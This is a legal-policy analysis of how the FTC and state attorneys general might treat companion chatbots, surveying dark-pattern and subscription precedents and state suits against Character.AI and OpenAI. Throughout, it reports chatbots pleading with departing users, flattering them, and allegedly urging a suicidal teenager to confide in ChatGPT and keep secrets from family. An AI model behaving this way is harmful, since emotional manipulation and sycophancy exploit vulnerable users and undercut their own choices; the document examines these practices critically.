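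### Whether a companion can be warm without pleading

Flourish gave no manipulative replies in the audit, which suggests that a companion app can be friendly and still let people leave. But it is a wellness app and the only one of the six that did not sell premium extras, and De Freitas and colleagues included it because they expected it to behave well. Its result doesn't show that an app for romance or fantasy could drop the pleas to stay without disappointing users who like them.

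The farewell experiment is better evidence on this point because the companion was equally warm in every group until the user said goodbye. So a developer can remove the plea, at least from a single message, without changing the rest of the conversation.

A fix might also be cheap. De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in their datasets by searching for 60 common expressions, including abbreviations and misspellings, and a manual check of a sample confirmed that the method was highly accurate. A company could use a similar list to detect goodbyes and instruct the model to reply with a friendly farewell. The list would sometimes flag a goodbye inside a story, and it would miss a user who only says that it's late, but a company would still struggle to argue that it can't afford the fix.

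Gradual escalation is harder to remove because it has no single moment at which a developer can intervene. Training that rewards a model for pleasing people may make it more comforting as well as more flattering, so suppressing the flattery could also make the assistant colder. The paying customers who persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o evidently valued something its successor didn't give them.

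Replika's users reacted even more strongly when the company removed erotic role-play from its app. De Freitas and colleagues describe their responses as similar to grief. These responses could reflect how much people valued their companions or an unhealthy dependence on them, and both may be true of the same person. If escalation created the attachment, it would be odd to let the company count the pain of ending it as a benefit of the practice.

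Users' pain still counts against the remedy, however they became attached. But Replika removed an entire feature and OpenAI removed an entire model, while an order against pleading could leave a companion's memory and most of its personality intact. These episodes give regulators a reason to avoid sudden, sweeping changes to companions that people already love, but they provide much less evidence about how much changing a companion's goodbyes would hurt users.

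### Consumer choice and compulsive use

Christopher Mufarrige directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, which would probably investigate a chatbot company accused of unfairness. In *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025*, Mufarrige (2025) gave three principles for the bureau's work, though he noted that his views were not necessarily the FTC's. He said that individuals and families know better than the government which products are good for them, that markets are complex and usually don't suit top-down solutions, and that the FTC works best when it relies on rigorous economic analysis. He concluded that the agency should use section 5 only where a company undermines consumer choice or where evidence satisfies the balancing test.

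An official with these views would presume that people who talk to a companion chatbot every evening benefit from it, even if it is free. Mufarrige cites an estimate that ten digital services provide American consumers with $1.29 trillion in value a year. He would probably oppose a broad rule about how affectionate a chatbot may be, and he would want measurements of harm, because a message that sounds manipulative may not have hurt anyone.

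These principles do not rule out every case. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026) supports narrow rules that rest on strong evidence and address a clearly defined market failure. A rule against pleading with users trying to cancel a subscription might qualify. He is also more willing to act for children. In the 2025 speech, he said there is "a Section 5 problem" when a practice causes them significant harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by any benefits. The FTC has ordered seven companies to provide information for a study of companion chatbots and young users, and Mufarrige says the agency must balance innovation against potential harms in that study.

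Chatbot companies will probably quote his explanation of why the FTC canceled its order against Rytr, the maker of the AI writing tool. He said the complaint had, among other faults, ignored "the obvious countervailing benefits AI provides". Although that sounds like a comparison with the benefits of AI as a whole, even the narrow approach would have counted the benefits of Rytr's review-generating service, because the FTC had accused the company of offering that service. A chatbot's plea when the user says goodbye is a much smaller part of a companion app, so the Rytr decision is weaker support for counting the benefits of the whole app.

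The main objection to relying on consumer choice is that time spent is a poor measure of welfare when use is compulsive. De Freitas and colleagues argue that emotional manipulation can produce results similar to addiction, because people continue after they meant to stop. They also note that sessions on companion apps are as long as those on gaming platforms, but that the apps lose many of their users in the long run. This pattern is consistent with people spending more time on the apps than they think worthwhile, but users could also be leaving because they get bored.

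Compulsive use can also distort more careful measures of value. An economist might ask how much someone would have to be paid to give up a companion chatbot for a month. A compulsive user might demand a large sum, which would make the companion look very beneficial. Economists would learn more by paying some users to stop for a month, comparing their sleep and social lives with those of users who continued, and then asking those who stopped whether they wanted to go back.

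Mufarrige and these critics ought to agree about users who say goodbye. These users have decided that leaving is better than staying, and a regulator who trusts consumers to judge their own interests should respect that decision. If a chatbot then pleads with them to stay, the extra minutes they spend talking are weak evidence of benefit, though some will change their minds and be glad they stayed. It is much harder to tell choice from compulsion when someone talks to a chatbot for hours and never tries to leave.

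The FTC does not ordinarily treat distress as a substantial injury, but section 5(n) does not require benefits to be tangible. A company could therefore try to count the comfort its companion chatbot provides as a benefit while objecting if the FTC counts the guilt it causes as a harm. In his 2026 speech, Mufarrige said that a properly crafted rule applies its assumptions "symmetrically across policy options". By that standard, a court that counts users' comfort should also count their distress, at least once the FTC has shown some tangible injury. It would be easier to measure benefits and harms by their effects on sleep, health and money, where the law already recognizes harm.

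### Applying the condition to the three chatbots

In Case A, where the companion pleads at every goodbye, the pleading probably has almost no benefit for most users, and a friendly farewell would be easy to provide instead. People who have chosen a clingy character for role-play are an exception, but the company could offer them a setting that allows pleading and is off by default, so their enjoyment does not justify pleading with everyone else. The FTC could still lose, because even a slight benefit could outweigh the harm unless some users lose more than half a minute.

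Case B, the general assistant that becomes more intimate over several weeks, is the most difficult. If the FTC defines the practice as the assistant's growing affection, the company can point to the support the assistant gives someone in an unhappy marriage and the risk that a less affectionate one would help less. These benefits may be large, and nobody has measured them well. The FTC would do better to accuse the company of releasing the assistant without testing how it behaves in long, emotional conversations. That would resemble the missing warning in *International Harvester*, because the benefit would be the money and time the company saved by skipping the test. Serious injury to even a few users would very likely outweigh what OpenAI saved by leaving a sycophancy test out of its GPT-4o launch checks. But a test for changes over several weeks would be slower and less reliable, and the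 FTC would have to show that the test would have prevented the harm.

The company has the weakest defense in Case C, where the companion pleads with a user who wants to cancel a paid plan. A message can be useful here if it offers a discount or warns that the user's saved conversations will disappear. "I would miss you" gives no such information, and the company can remove it without changing how the companion otherwise behaves. If a quarter of the 20,000 people in the earlier example were happy to have kept their $15 plan, the unwanted payments would fall from $300,000 to $225,000, and the company could count as a benefit whatever those 5,000 people gained beyond the price. Their gains would equal the other users' losses only if they valued the extra month at an average of $60 each. Even then, the company would have to explain why a plain reminder of what the plan includes would not have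 persuaded them to stay.

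## What the dark-pattern and subscription cases established

Case C, in which a companion chatbot pleads with a user who wants to cancel a paid plan, resembles many cases the FTC has already brought. Most of them concern subscription traps, plans that people can enter easily or without real consent but struggle to cancel. Others concern dark patterns that led people to buy things by accident. Almost all of these cases settled, so they are better evidence of what the FTC was willing to allege and what companies would pay to end a dispute than of what a court would accept.

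### How ROSCA makes these cases easier

The FTC's main tool against subscription traps is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, or ROSCA. It covers online plans that keep charging customers until they cancel. The seller must disclose the terms clearly before taking billing details, get the customer's informed consent before charging, and offer a simple way to stop the charges.

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) against the messaging app NGL explains that a violation of ROSCA automatically counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under section 5. The FTC therefore doesn't have to prove the three conditions of the unfairness test. If a company hid its renewal terms, it doesn't matter whether a careful customer could have avoided the charge or whether other customers liked the service. ROSCA also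 lets the FTC seek refunds and, if the company knew enough about what it was doing, civil penalties for a first violation. Both are hard to get in an ordinary unfairness case.

ROSCA applies only to recurring charges, though. A free companion that begs its users to stay cannot violate it.

| Case | What the design allegedly did | Law charged | Main injury alleged | Outcome | What carries over to a chatbot |
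| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match Group, dating sites (2019) | Advertised romantic interest from accounts that were probably scams, and made cancellation difficult | Deception, unfairness, ROSCA | Subscription fees | $14 million settlement in 2025 | False affection that sells a subscription |
| ABCmouse, a children's learning site (2020) | Put six to nine screens between parents and cancellation | Deception, unfairness, ROSCA | Renewal charges without consent | $10 million settlement | A "before you go" message that users must get past to stop paying |
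| Vonage, an internet phone company (2022) | Made customers talk to a sales agent before canceling | ROSCA, section 5 | Charges without consent | $100 million in refunds | A compulsory conversation as an obstacle |
| Epic Games, maker of *Fortnite* (2022) | Charged players after one press of a confusing button | Unfairness | Accidental purchases | $245 million in refunds | Unfairness without a false statement, if there is an unwanted charge |
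| Amazon Prime (2023) | Enrolled people without their consent and complicated cancellation | Section 5, ROSCA | Unwanted membership fees | $2.5 billion settlement in 2025 | A plain "no" button in place of a loaded one |
| NGL Labs, an anonymous messaging app (2024) | Sent fake personal messages, then charged people who wanted to know the sender | Deception, unfairness toward minors, ROSCA, children's privacy law | Subscription fees, bullying and self-harm | $5 million settlement and a ban on users under 18 | Emotional messages that lead to a sale, especially to minors |
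| JustAnswer, a site that sells experts' answers (2026) | Obscured a recurring monthly fee | Section 5, ROSCA | Subscription fees | Suit filed in January | Little beyond the duty to disclose the price |

### Obstacles to canceling

ABCmouse promised parents "Easy Cancellation". According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2020), to cancel, parents first had to find a small link labeled "Cancellation Policy", which led to the cancellation screens rather than a policy. The first screen often didn't mention cancellation at all. A parent who said a child had lost interest saw a page headed "Before You Go…", saying many children loved the site's aquarium and hamster. Clicking through to see the hamster ended the cancellation without warning, and the membership continued.

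The hamster page is a mild emotional appeal, but the FTC mainly objected that the company kept charging parents. Between 2015 and 2018, hundreds of thousands of people started the cancellation process but stayed subscribed, although some presumably changed their minds. The FTC (2020) also accused the company of unfairly billing people without authorization, and said that the difficult cancellation process stopped customers from avoiding further charges. The charges met the unfairness test's first condition, substantial injury, and the obstacles to cancelling helped meet the second, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury.

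Vonage used phone agents, rather than screen design, to discourage customers from cancelling. Between 2017 and 2022, customers could sign up online at any hour but could cancel only by speaking to one of these "retention" agents. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2022) alleges that the agents had to ask probing questions, make at least two alternative offers and overcome the customer's resistance. Vonage paid them partly according to their "save rate", the share of callers they talked out of leaving, and disciplined those who didn't try. One employee observed that many of these customers had already moved their phone numbers to another company and "do NOT want to have a Save conversation".

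Besides the sales pitch, Vonage's customers faced long waits, dropped calls, callbacks that never came and unexpected termination fees. The FTC charged Vonage under ROSCA and, under section 5, with billing people without their consent. Kelley Drye's *The FTC's case against Vonage* points out that it isn't clear whether each practice alone would have broken the law. So the case doesn't establish that it is illegal for a company to try to change a customer's mind.

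The Vonage settlement defined dark patterns broadly, though the definition binds only Vonage. *FTC Flexes ROSCA Muscle with $100 Million Dark Patterns Settlement with Vonage* (Dori, 2022) quotes the definition, which covers an interface that "has the effect of impeding consumers' expression of preference". Under that wording, the company's intent doesn't matter, and it would be hard to argue that a chat window isn't an interface.

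Amazon's case involved by far the most money, with a settlement of $2.5 billion. The FTC alleged that Amazon enrolled millions of people in Prime, its paid membership program, without their consent and made it hard for them to leave. In internal documents, employees called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". A week before the settlement, the judge ruled that Amazon had violated at least one part of ROSCA, according to JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* (2025). The ruling was about Amazon taking billing details at checkout before it disclosed the terms, not about pressure on customers.

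Amazon settled after opening arguments and admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million people, an average of about $43 each, and to pay a $1 billion penalty. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) links the penalty to the alleged ROSCA violations, which shows why the FTC prefers that statute to a claim of unfairness alone. Amazon maintains that the settlement only requires it to keep the sign-up and cancellation process it already had (Ho, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*).

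One term of the FTC's settlement bars Amazon from labeling the button for declining Prime "No, I don't want Free Shipping", a wording that makes customers feel foolish for declining. A companion chatbot that asks a departing subscriber "Why would you do that?" applies similar pressure. But the remedy was a clear button for declining Prime, and the FTC did not have to show that the old button had upset anyone.

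### Unfairness without a subscription

Epic Games is the most useful of these precedents for the unfairness test because the FTC didn't rely on ROSCA or deception. The first of its two billing counts alleged that charging players without their informed consent was unfair, as the law firm summary *Two Epic Cases from the FTC* explains. The other concerned Epic locking the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their credit card companies.

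Epic's *Fortnite* sells costumes and dance moves for a virtual currency. On a PlayStation, the preview button varied between items, and pressing the wrong one bought the item immediately. The FTC says Epic received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges. Employees suggested a confirmation screen, but Epic worried that it would reduce "impulse purchases". A designer who had deliberately hidden the refund option asked whether to make it easier to find, and a superior answered that "it is perfect where it is at". The FTC barred Epic from using dark patterns to charge people.

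The practice could be unfair without anyone lying to these players, which helps a regulator who wants to challenge a chatbot's plea to stay. But an accidental purchase is a clear event, since the player either meant to buy the costume or didn't, and the price is on record. A user who stays for another ten minutes after a plea has typed every reply on purpose. Some of those users will wish they had left, but a regulator can't identify them from the chat log.

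### Fake affection at Match and NGL

Two of the cases involve messages that appealed to people's emotions. In 2019, the FTC accused Match Group, which runs several dating services, of advertising Match.com with messages from accounts it had already flagged as likely scams. People who hadn't paid got an email saying that someone was interested in them, and they had to subscribe to find out who. The FTC, citing Match's own analysis, said people bought 499,691 subscriptions between June 2016 and May 2018 within a day of receiving such an advertisement.

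A court dismissed the claims about those messages in 2022. It relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post, because scammers, not Match, had written the messages. The FTC continued with claims about a misleading guarantee, difficult cancellation and Match's practice of locking out customers who disputed a charge. Match settled in August 2025.

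NGL's app, which let people invite anonymous comments from friends, had fewer than 1,000 downloads in its first six months. The FTC alleges that NGL then began sending its users computer-generated messages that seemed to come from people they knew, in order to increase downloads, sharing and time in the app. The messages included "I miss you" and "I wish we talked more", and more menacing ones such as "I know what you did". Joao Figueiredo, one of the two founders, wrote that the messages seemed "designed to make the user feel something". NGL put a button under each message offering to reveal the sender, at first for $9.99 a week, but users who paid got only hints, such as what kind of phone the sender had used.

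NGL's software told people they were missed in order to keep them engaged, much as a companion chatbot might, but the FTC charged the fake messages as deception because no friend had sent them. NGL's own observations suggest that the messages depended on this lie to keep users. Figueiredo noticed that users were more likely to quit in countries where English wasn't the main language, because a message in English was obviously fake. Companion users know that software wrote "I miss you", but participants in the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues still stayed longer. A regulator could bring the same deception claim only for users who believe the chatbot really has feelings.

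The FTC did bring an unfairness claim against NGL, but on a different theory. It alleged that the company marketed an anonymous messaging app to children and teenagers knowing that such apps harm them. Users had reported bullying, threats, self-harm and attempted suicide. According to the FTC, NGL agreed to pay $5 million and never again offer an anonymous messaging app to anyone under 18. In January 2026 the FTC announced how defrauded customers could claim refunds.

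The commissioners disagreed about how far this theory goes. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called it "novel" and denied that marketing an anonymous app to teenagers is always unfair. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, gave the example of an app that would let teenagers ask anonymously about mental health treatment. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC at the time, has cited NGL in a letter to New York's governor as proof that the ban on unfair practices is crucial for protecting minors from online harassment.

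Ferguson's reason for supporting the claim may matter more for chatbots than his reservations do. He thought NGL acted unfairly because it sent minors distressing messages, designed to make them doubt their social worth, in order to sell them something. He called this "tailormade to manipulate the vulnerable teenage psyche". A companion chatbot that made a 14-year-old feel guilty until she bought an upgrade would fit that description fairly well, although the cases would differ if the chatbot hadn't also lied, as NGL had.

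Two months later, Ferguson (2024) set out the limits of his view in a speech, *Staying in Our Lane*, arguing that the FTC should protect people only "in their capacity as consumers". He said it shouldn't punish companies because an advertisement upset someone, any more than it protects people from upsetting films or books. Since he now chairs the agency, a company accused of emotional escalation will probably quote this speech and compare its companion chatbot to an upsetting book. A regulator could answer that he was talking about advertisements, and that he accepted in the same speech that the FTC may act against unfairness "in the sale and discharge of the service". A companion's plea is part of the service. Still, he seems unlikely to approve a case in which the only injury is that users felt bad.

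### What the FTC has counted as injury

Several of these cases include unfairness claims, usually because a company charged people without their consent. None of the seven treats lost time as the main injury. Rohit Chopra, an FTC commissioner when the agency sued ABCmouse, criticized the site for "wasting families' time" with pages that urged them to stay, but he was describing how the site made a billing problem worse. The judge in the earlier case over Amazon's in-app purchases also tied lost time to billing, counting the hours parents spent seeking refunds for unauthorized charges.

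Emotional harm has a larger role only in cases involving minors. The NGL claim and the separate claim over *Fortnite*'s default chat settings both combined it with threats to children's safety. Private and state suits over addictive social media have gone further. One court found it plausible that some of Meta's design features were unfair or unconscionable, though Section 230 protected most of them (opinion on FindLaw).

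The analogy with the subscription cases is therefore strong for Case C and weak for Cases A and B. In Case C, the user wants to stop paying and the company uses its software to try to prevent it, as happened at ABCmouse and Vonage. ROSCA also avoids a problem with the unfairness test, which is that an adult who could ignore the plea and press a working cancel button could probably have avoided the charge. Under ROSCA, the FTC would only have to show that canceling wasn't simple. Canceling might still count as simple if one plea appeared next to a working button, but probably not if the user had to answer five pleas before the button appeared.

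Cases A and B usually involve no unauthorized charge. In Case A, the companion pleads with someone who only wants to end a conversation. The Epic case helps a little, because it confirms that a manipulative design can be unfair without a lie, but it doesn't suggest that lost time can take the place of lost money as an injury. In Case B, the general assistant becomes more intimate over several weeks, and none of these cases involved anything similar. The FTC could rely on them if the assistant used the relationship to sell something, as ChatGPT allegedly did when it urged Allan Brooks to upgrade, but it would then be suing over the sale, with the flattery only as background.

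The FTC's record shows that nobody has tested the broader theory, not that it has considered cases like A and B and found them lawful. The agency chooses cases that it can win and that produce refunds, and unwanted charges are easy to prove and to repay. The first regulator to bring a case on the broader theory would have to argue it from the three conditions with little help from precedent.

### The cancellation rule

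ROSCA doesn't define a "simple" way to cancel. In October 2024, the FTC adopted the "click to cancel" rule, which would have required canceling to be at least as easy as signing up. It also would have barred companies from making customers talk to a live or virtual representative, such as a chatbot, to cancel, unless they had dealt with one when they signed up. The second requirement would have prohibited the worst version of Case C, in which the user has to get past the companion to reach the cancel button.

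An earlier draft of the rule would have required companies to ask departing customers whether they wanted to hear an offer before trying to persuade them to stay. The FTC left this requirement out of the final rule. So even if the rule had survived, a companion chatbot could probably have pleaded with users to stay as long as a working cancel button was available.

The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the whole rule on procedural grounds in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect. When the FTC proposes a rule that will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, it must publish a preliminary analysis of the costs, benefits and alternatives. The agency skipped this analysis because it estimated that the effect would be smaller. An administrative law judge later found that the effect would exceed the threshold, but the FTC went ahead without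 giving the public a chance to comment on a preliminary analysis.

In early 2026, the FTC started again with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which it asked the public whether to write a new rule and what the rule should contain. Before adopting one, the FTC must still publish a proposal, with the analysis it skipped last time, and consider comments on that proposal.

In the meantime, the FTC can get similar results one company at a time. The Amazon settlement came less than three months after the court's decision. It requires Amazon to let people cancel by the same method they used to sign up, through a process that isn't difficult, costly or time-consuming. The order doesn't bind companion apps, but one that charges a monthly fee would be wise to meet the same standard.

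### Warnings about attachment to a bot

Regulators and advocates have already applied some of these ideas to companion chatbots. In posts beginning in 2023, FTC staff warned companies not to exploit people's attachment to a bot, for example by getting them to pay for more services or by manipulating them when they try to cancel. This conduct is very close to Case C, and the staff described it before researchers had audited how companion chatbots respond to goodbyes.

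These posts would carry little weight in court because they express the views of staff and neither create a rule nor bind the commissioners. The agency's leadership has also changed, and *Wired* reported in 2025 that the FTC had removed several of its earlier posts about AI. A company could no longer assume that an old post reflects the agency's position, though it also couldn't claim that the industry had no warning. The warning about cancellation may be more likely than the rest to reflect the current leadership's position, because it concerns a sale and so falls within the limits Ferguson set in his speech.

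In January 2025, the advocacy groups Young People's Alliance, Encode and Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate the companion app Replika. They alleged that Replika made misleading claims about its benefits and encouraged emotional dependence, partly by sending very intimate messages early in a relationship. They also alleged that it prompted users to buy upgrades during emotionally or sexually charged conversations.

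The allegation about upgrades most resembles the FTC's earlier cases because it describes a product encouraging a feeling and then charging for it, as NGL allegedly did. The claim about dependence is closer to Cases A and B and would face the same problems. Later evidence helps the petition somewhat. In the 2025 audit, 31 percent of Replika's replies to goodbyes were manipulative, but the audit didn't measure dependence or spending.

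Petitions of this kind sometimes come before a lawsuit. In October 2023, the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2023) asked the FTC to act against NGL, arguing that marketing the app to minors was unfair. The FTC sued about nine months later and made the same argument, though it may already have been investigating, so the petition may not have caused the suit. Replika's owner, by contrast, was not among the seven companies that the FTC ordered in September 2025 to provide information about companion chatbots.

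### Whether a conversation has an exit to obstruct

A chatbot company could object that the subscription cases all involve a fixed path. ABCmouse built particular screens in a particular order, so a regulator could count them and identify the links that trapped people. In a conversation, the model writes each reply as it goes, no two users see the same sequence, and a user can leave at any point without permission. On this view, a companion's plea to stay can't obstruct the exit because leaving involves no steps.

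One reply is that a goodbye works as an exit button. The user signals that the conversation is over, and the software responds with a reason to stay. ABCmouse's "Before You Go…" page did much the same to a parent who had clicked "Continue". De Freitas and colleagues could identify goodbyes accurately from a list of common expressions, so a company can find them in its own records. The FTC's order in *LabMD* failed because it did not identify a particular practice for the company to stop. An order saying "Do not plead with users who have said goodbye" could help avoid that problem because it is reasonably specific.

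The comparison fails in one respect, because parents had to get through ABCmouse's screens to stop the charges, while chatbot users can leave without saying goodbye. Most people did so in the conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined. A plea in response to a goodbye therefore delays mainly those who want to leave politely. The argument identifies the practice well, but it doesn't show that the practice traps anyone.

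Vonage is a better answer to the objection about fixed paths, because customers had to talk to an agent to cancel. The agents improvised, but the FTC could still describe the practice by pointing to what Vonage required of them and what it paid them for. A regulator could examine a chatbot in the same way, by asking whether the developer rewarded the model for keeping users in the chat or subscribed. An agent with a bonus for a high save rate and a model trained on retention will both tend to find words that persuade people to stay, even if nobody wrote a script.

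But Vonage's customers had to have that conversation before the company would stop charging them. The FTC would have had a much weaker case if Vonage had put a working cancel button on its website and made the call optional. Case C has the same weakness when people cancel a companion app through Apple's or Google's subscription settings, as many do. The companion can't speak to them there, and a plea in the chat window doesn't make those settings any harder to use. The FTC's best case would be against an app that sells subscriptions on its own website and sends anyone who wants to cancel to the companion first.

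## Chatbot cases filed so far and the defences they meet

State attorneys general have begun to test the broader theory that the FTC has not pursued. In 2026 at least ten states sued chatbot companies under their consumer protection laws. The states allege that chatbots flatter people, feign affection and keep them talking, but they also make many other allegations, from bad tax advice to mass shootings. It matters which legal claim, or "count", contains the emotional allegations, because a state could win a claim about children's data without any court deciding whether a chatbot's feigned affection was unfair.

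### The FTC's referral on Snap

In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department. The complaint alleged that My AI, a chatbot in Snap's messaging app, posed risks and harms to young users. The three Democratic commissioners voted for the referral, and the two Republicans did not take part. The FTC did not publish the complaint or say in its announcement what My AI had allegedly told users.

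Ferguson, then one of the Republican commissioners, published a dissent arguing that the complaint misapplied section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment's limits on government power over speech. He became chair within a week. The dissent is therefore much better evidence than the referral of what the FTC would do now, because Ferguson would vote on any federal case against a chatbot company and has already raised the speech objection. He has not dropped the subject, though, and the FTC later ordered Snap and six other companies to provide information about companion chatbots.

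### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, and its two founders on January 8, 2026. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the company's statement to users on its help page that characters "are good at pretending to be real". It also quotes Noam Shazeer, one of the founders, who said in 2023 that large companies worry about launching products that "can say anything" and that a startup can move faster. In another interview that year, he predicted that the product would be "super super helpful" to people who are lonely or depressed.

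In Count I, Kentucky accuses Character Technologies of unfair and deceptive practices, mostly over its safety claims. The state alleges that the company called its product safe and never disclosed that the chatbots would manipulate users psychologically and encourage isolation, so the main offense alleged is hiding the manipulation.

The emotional design appears in Count II, which is about children's data. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the chatbots' conversations were "intentionally modeled to simulate friendship, empathy, and trust", that children then confided in the chatbots, and that the company used what they said to improve its model and earn subscription revenue. In this account, the simulated friendship led children to share private information, and the injury is the loss of that information. A court could accept all of this without deciding whether a child's attachment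 to a chatbot is an injury.

Character Technologies announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats. Kentucky responds that children can get around the restriction with a false birth date and that the company could reverse a voluntary change at any time. If the restriction works, it weakens the case for a court order about future conduct, but the company could still face penalties for earlier conduct.

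### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts and covers much besides emotion, including invented court cases in lawyers' filings, a shooting at Florida State University and Altman's career before OpenAI.

In the part about emotional design, Florida alleges that OpenAI profits when ChatGPT agrees with users and prolongs their conversations. ChatGPT refers to itself as "I", calls itself a friend and suggests further topics, allegedly to gather training data and sell more expensive subscriptions. Florida cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio alone is weak evidence, because a chatbot that gets mostly reasonable questions will often say yes. Florida also retells the story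 of Allan Brooks, the Ontario recruiter, and cites a former OpenAI safety researcher's finding that ChatGPT flattered him in 91 percent of their communications.

The allegation that best connects emotional escalation to a grave injury concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself. He allegedly told ChatGPT that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave it, and offered their conversation as "the first place where someone actually sees you". If accurate, this means the chatbot encouraged him to confide in it instead of his family while his life was in danger, which is worse than failing to offer a helpline number.

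Four of Florida's counts rely on its consumer protection statute. The table shows how these counts and Kentucky's first two use the emotional allegations.

| Count | Wrong alleged | Emotional allegation | Federal conditions the count mentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kentucky, I | Unfair and deceptive practices, mainly safety claims | The company hid that chatbots manipulate and isolate users | Injury, avoidability |
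| Kentucky, II | Unfair use of children's data | Simulated friendship led children to confide | Injury, benefits |
| Florida, I | Unfairness | Features promote compulsive use, and the product feigns human emotion | All three |
| Florida, II | Unconscionability | The same, but compulsive use only by children | Injury |
| Florida, III | Deception | ChatGPT misrepresents itself as having human characteristics | Injury |
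| Florida, IV | Unfair collection of children's data | None of its own | All three |

Count I, the most relevant here, lists ten allegedly unfair acts. They include offering features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use" and offering a product that claims to have human emotions to win users' trust and further engagement. Those two allegations come close to a claim that emotional escalation is unfair, although the second is partly a deception claim because it also alleges a falsehood.

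Florida does little to connect these acts to the three conditions of the unfairness test. Count I quotes the conditions in a single sentence, and Count IV repeats that sentence almost word for word in a claim about data from children under 13. Count IV may not need the unfairness test, because Florida law treats a violation of certain other consumer statutes as a violation of its own, and the state relies on the federal children's privacy law in this way.

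Where the Florida Attorney General does weigh harms against benefits, the comparison helps OpenAI. The Attorney General says three times in the complaint that the harms outweigh any benefits of using ChatGPT. That invites a judge to consider everything ChatGPT does for its users, although under *International Harvester* the state could weigh the harms against the benefits of feigned emotion alone. The Attorney General also says that consumers can't avoid the dangers because OpenAI doesn't publicize them. OpenAI could answer that argument, at least for the future, by adding a prominent warning.

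Some of Florida's evidence about dependence comes from products other than ChatGPT. The state uses a Drexel University study to show that teenagers become attached to "AI such as ChatGPT", but the study's title refers to companion chatbots, and its data are posts on Reddit. Florida also cites a survey in which 23 percent of teenagers who use AI chatbots said they had felt manipulated or pressured, but that figure covers chatbots in general. The four-week experiment Florida cites did test ChatGPT, but participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum. At trial, the state would need evidence about ChatGPT specifically.

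Florida has an advantage over the FTC because its law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, even a first one. Willful violations include those where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair. Kentucky can seek up to $2,000 per willful violation.

### The eight suits of October 2026

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to build trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans.

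Under this theory, emotional design is the first step toward some other harm. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people, and that Arizona alleges it sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities what they have told it. Arizona's allegation is more useful for an unfairness case because if a chatbot persuades a teenager to keep a conversation secret, the parents lose their chance to prevent the injury, and the practice itself makes the harm harder to avoid.

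Deception claims are also prominent. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* makes the accusation in its title, and Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of "lying to Iowans" about safety. Alleging deception is sensible for the states because it is easier to prove that a company gave a false assurance of safety than that its chatbot was unfairly warm.

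OpenAI replied that it has built protections for teenagers, including parental controls and break reminders. It also said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of its teenage users use it for learning, information or productivity. These figures suggest that most teenagers do not have an intense relationship with ChatGPT, but a small group could still be talking to it for hours, and the injuries the states describe would probably be concentrated in that group.

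### How the meaning of "unfair" varies

The same conduct could be unfair in one of these states and not in another. Iowa's statute, almost exactly like section 5(n), defines an unfair practice as one that causes substantial, unavoidable injury that benefits do not outweigh. Kansas prohibits deceptive and "unconscionable" practices rather than unfair ones. Kentucky prohibits unfair practices but defines "unfair" to mean unconscionable, a word courts usually reserve for grossly one-sided dealings.

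Other states still use the factors the FTC announced with its 1964 cigarette rule, and Connecticut's courts call their test "the cigarette rule". Under a 2003 Florida Supreme Court decision, a practice is unfair if it offends established public policy and is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous "or substantially injurious to consumers". The "or" suggests that a state could win without proving substantial injury. But a Florida appeals court applied the three federal conditions in 2014, and the state's attorney general invokes both tests.

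The older wording would help the state most in Case A, where a companion pleads whenever the user says goodbye. The state could argue that programming or allowing a companion to beg lonely people for attention is unscrupulous, whereas the federal test requires it to explain why a delay of less than a minute is a substantial injury. A cautious judge might still ask for evidence of injury, partly because Florida's statute tells courts to give great weight to federal interpretations of section 5.

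Unconscionability fits emotional design less well. Florida states in its complaint that unconscionability requires both a lack of meaningful choice and unreasonably one-sided contract terms. A companion chatbot's plea is not a contract term, so Florida argues that OpenAI offers its terms of use on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, as nearly every website does.

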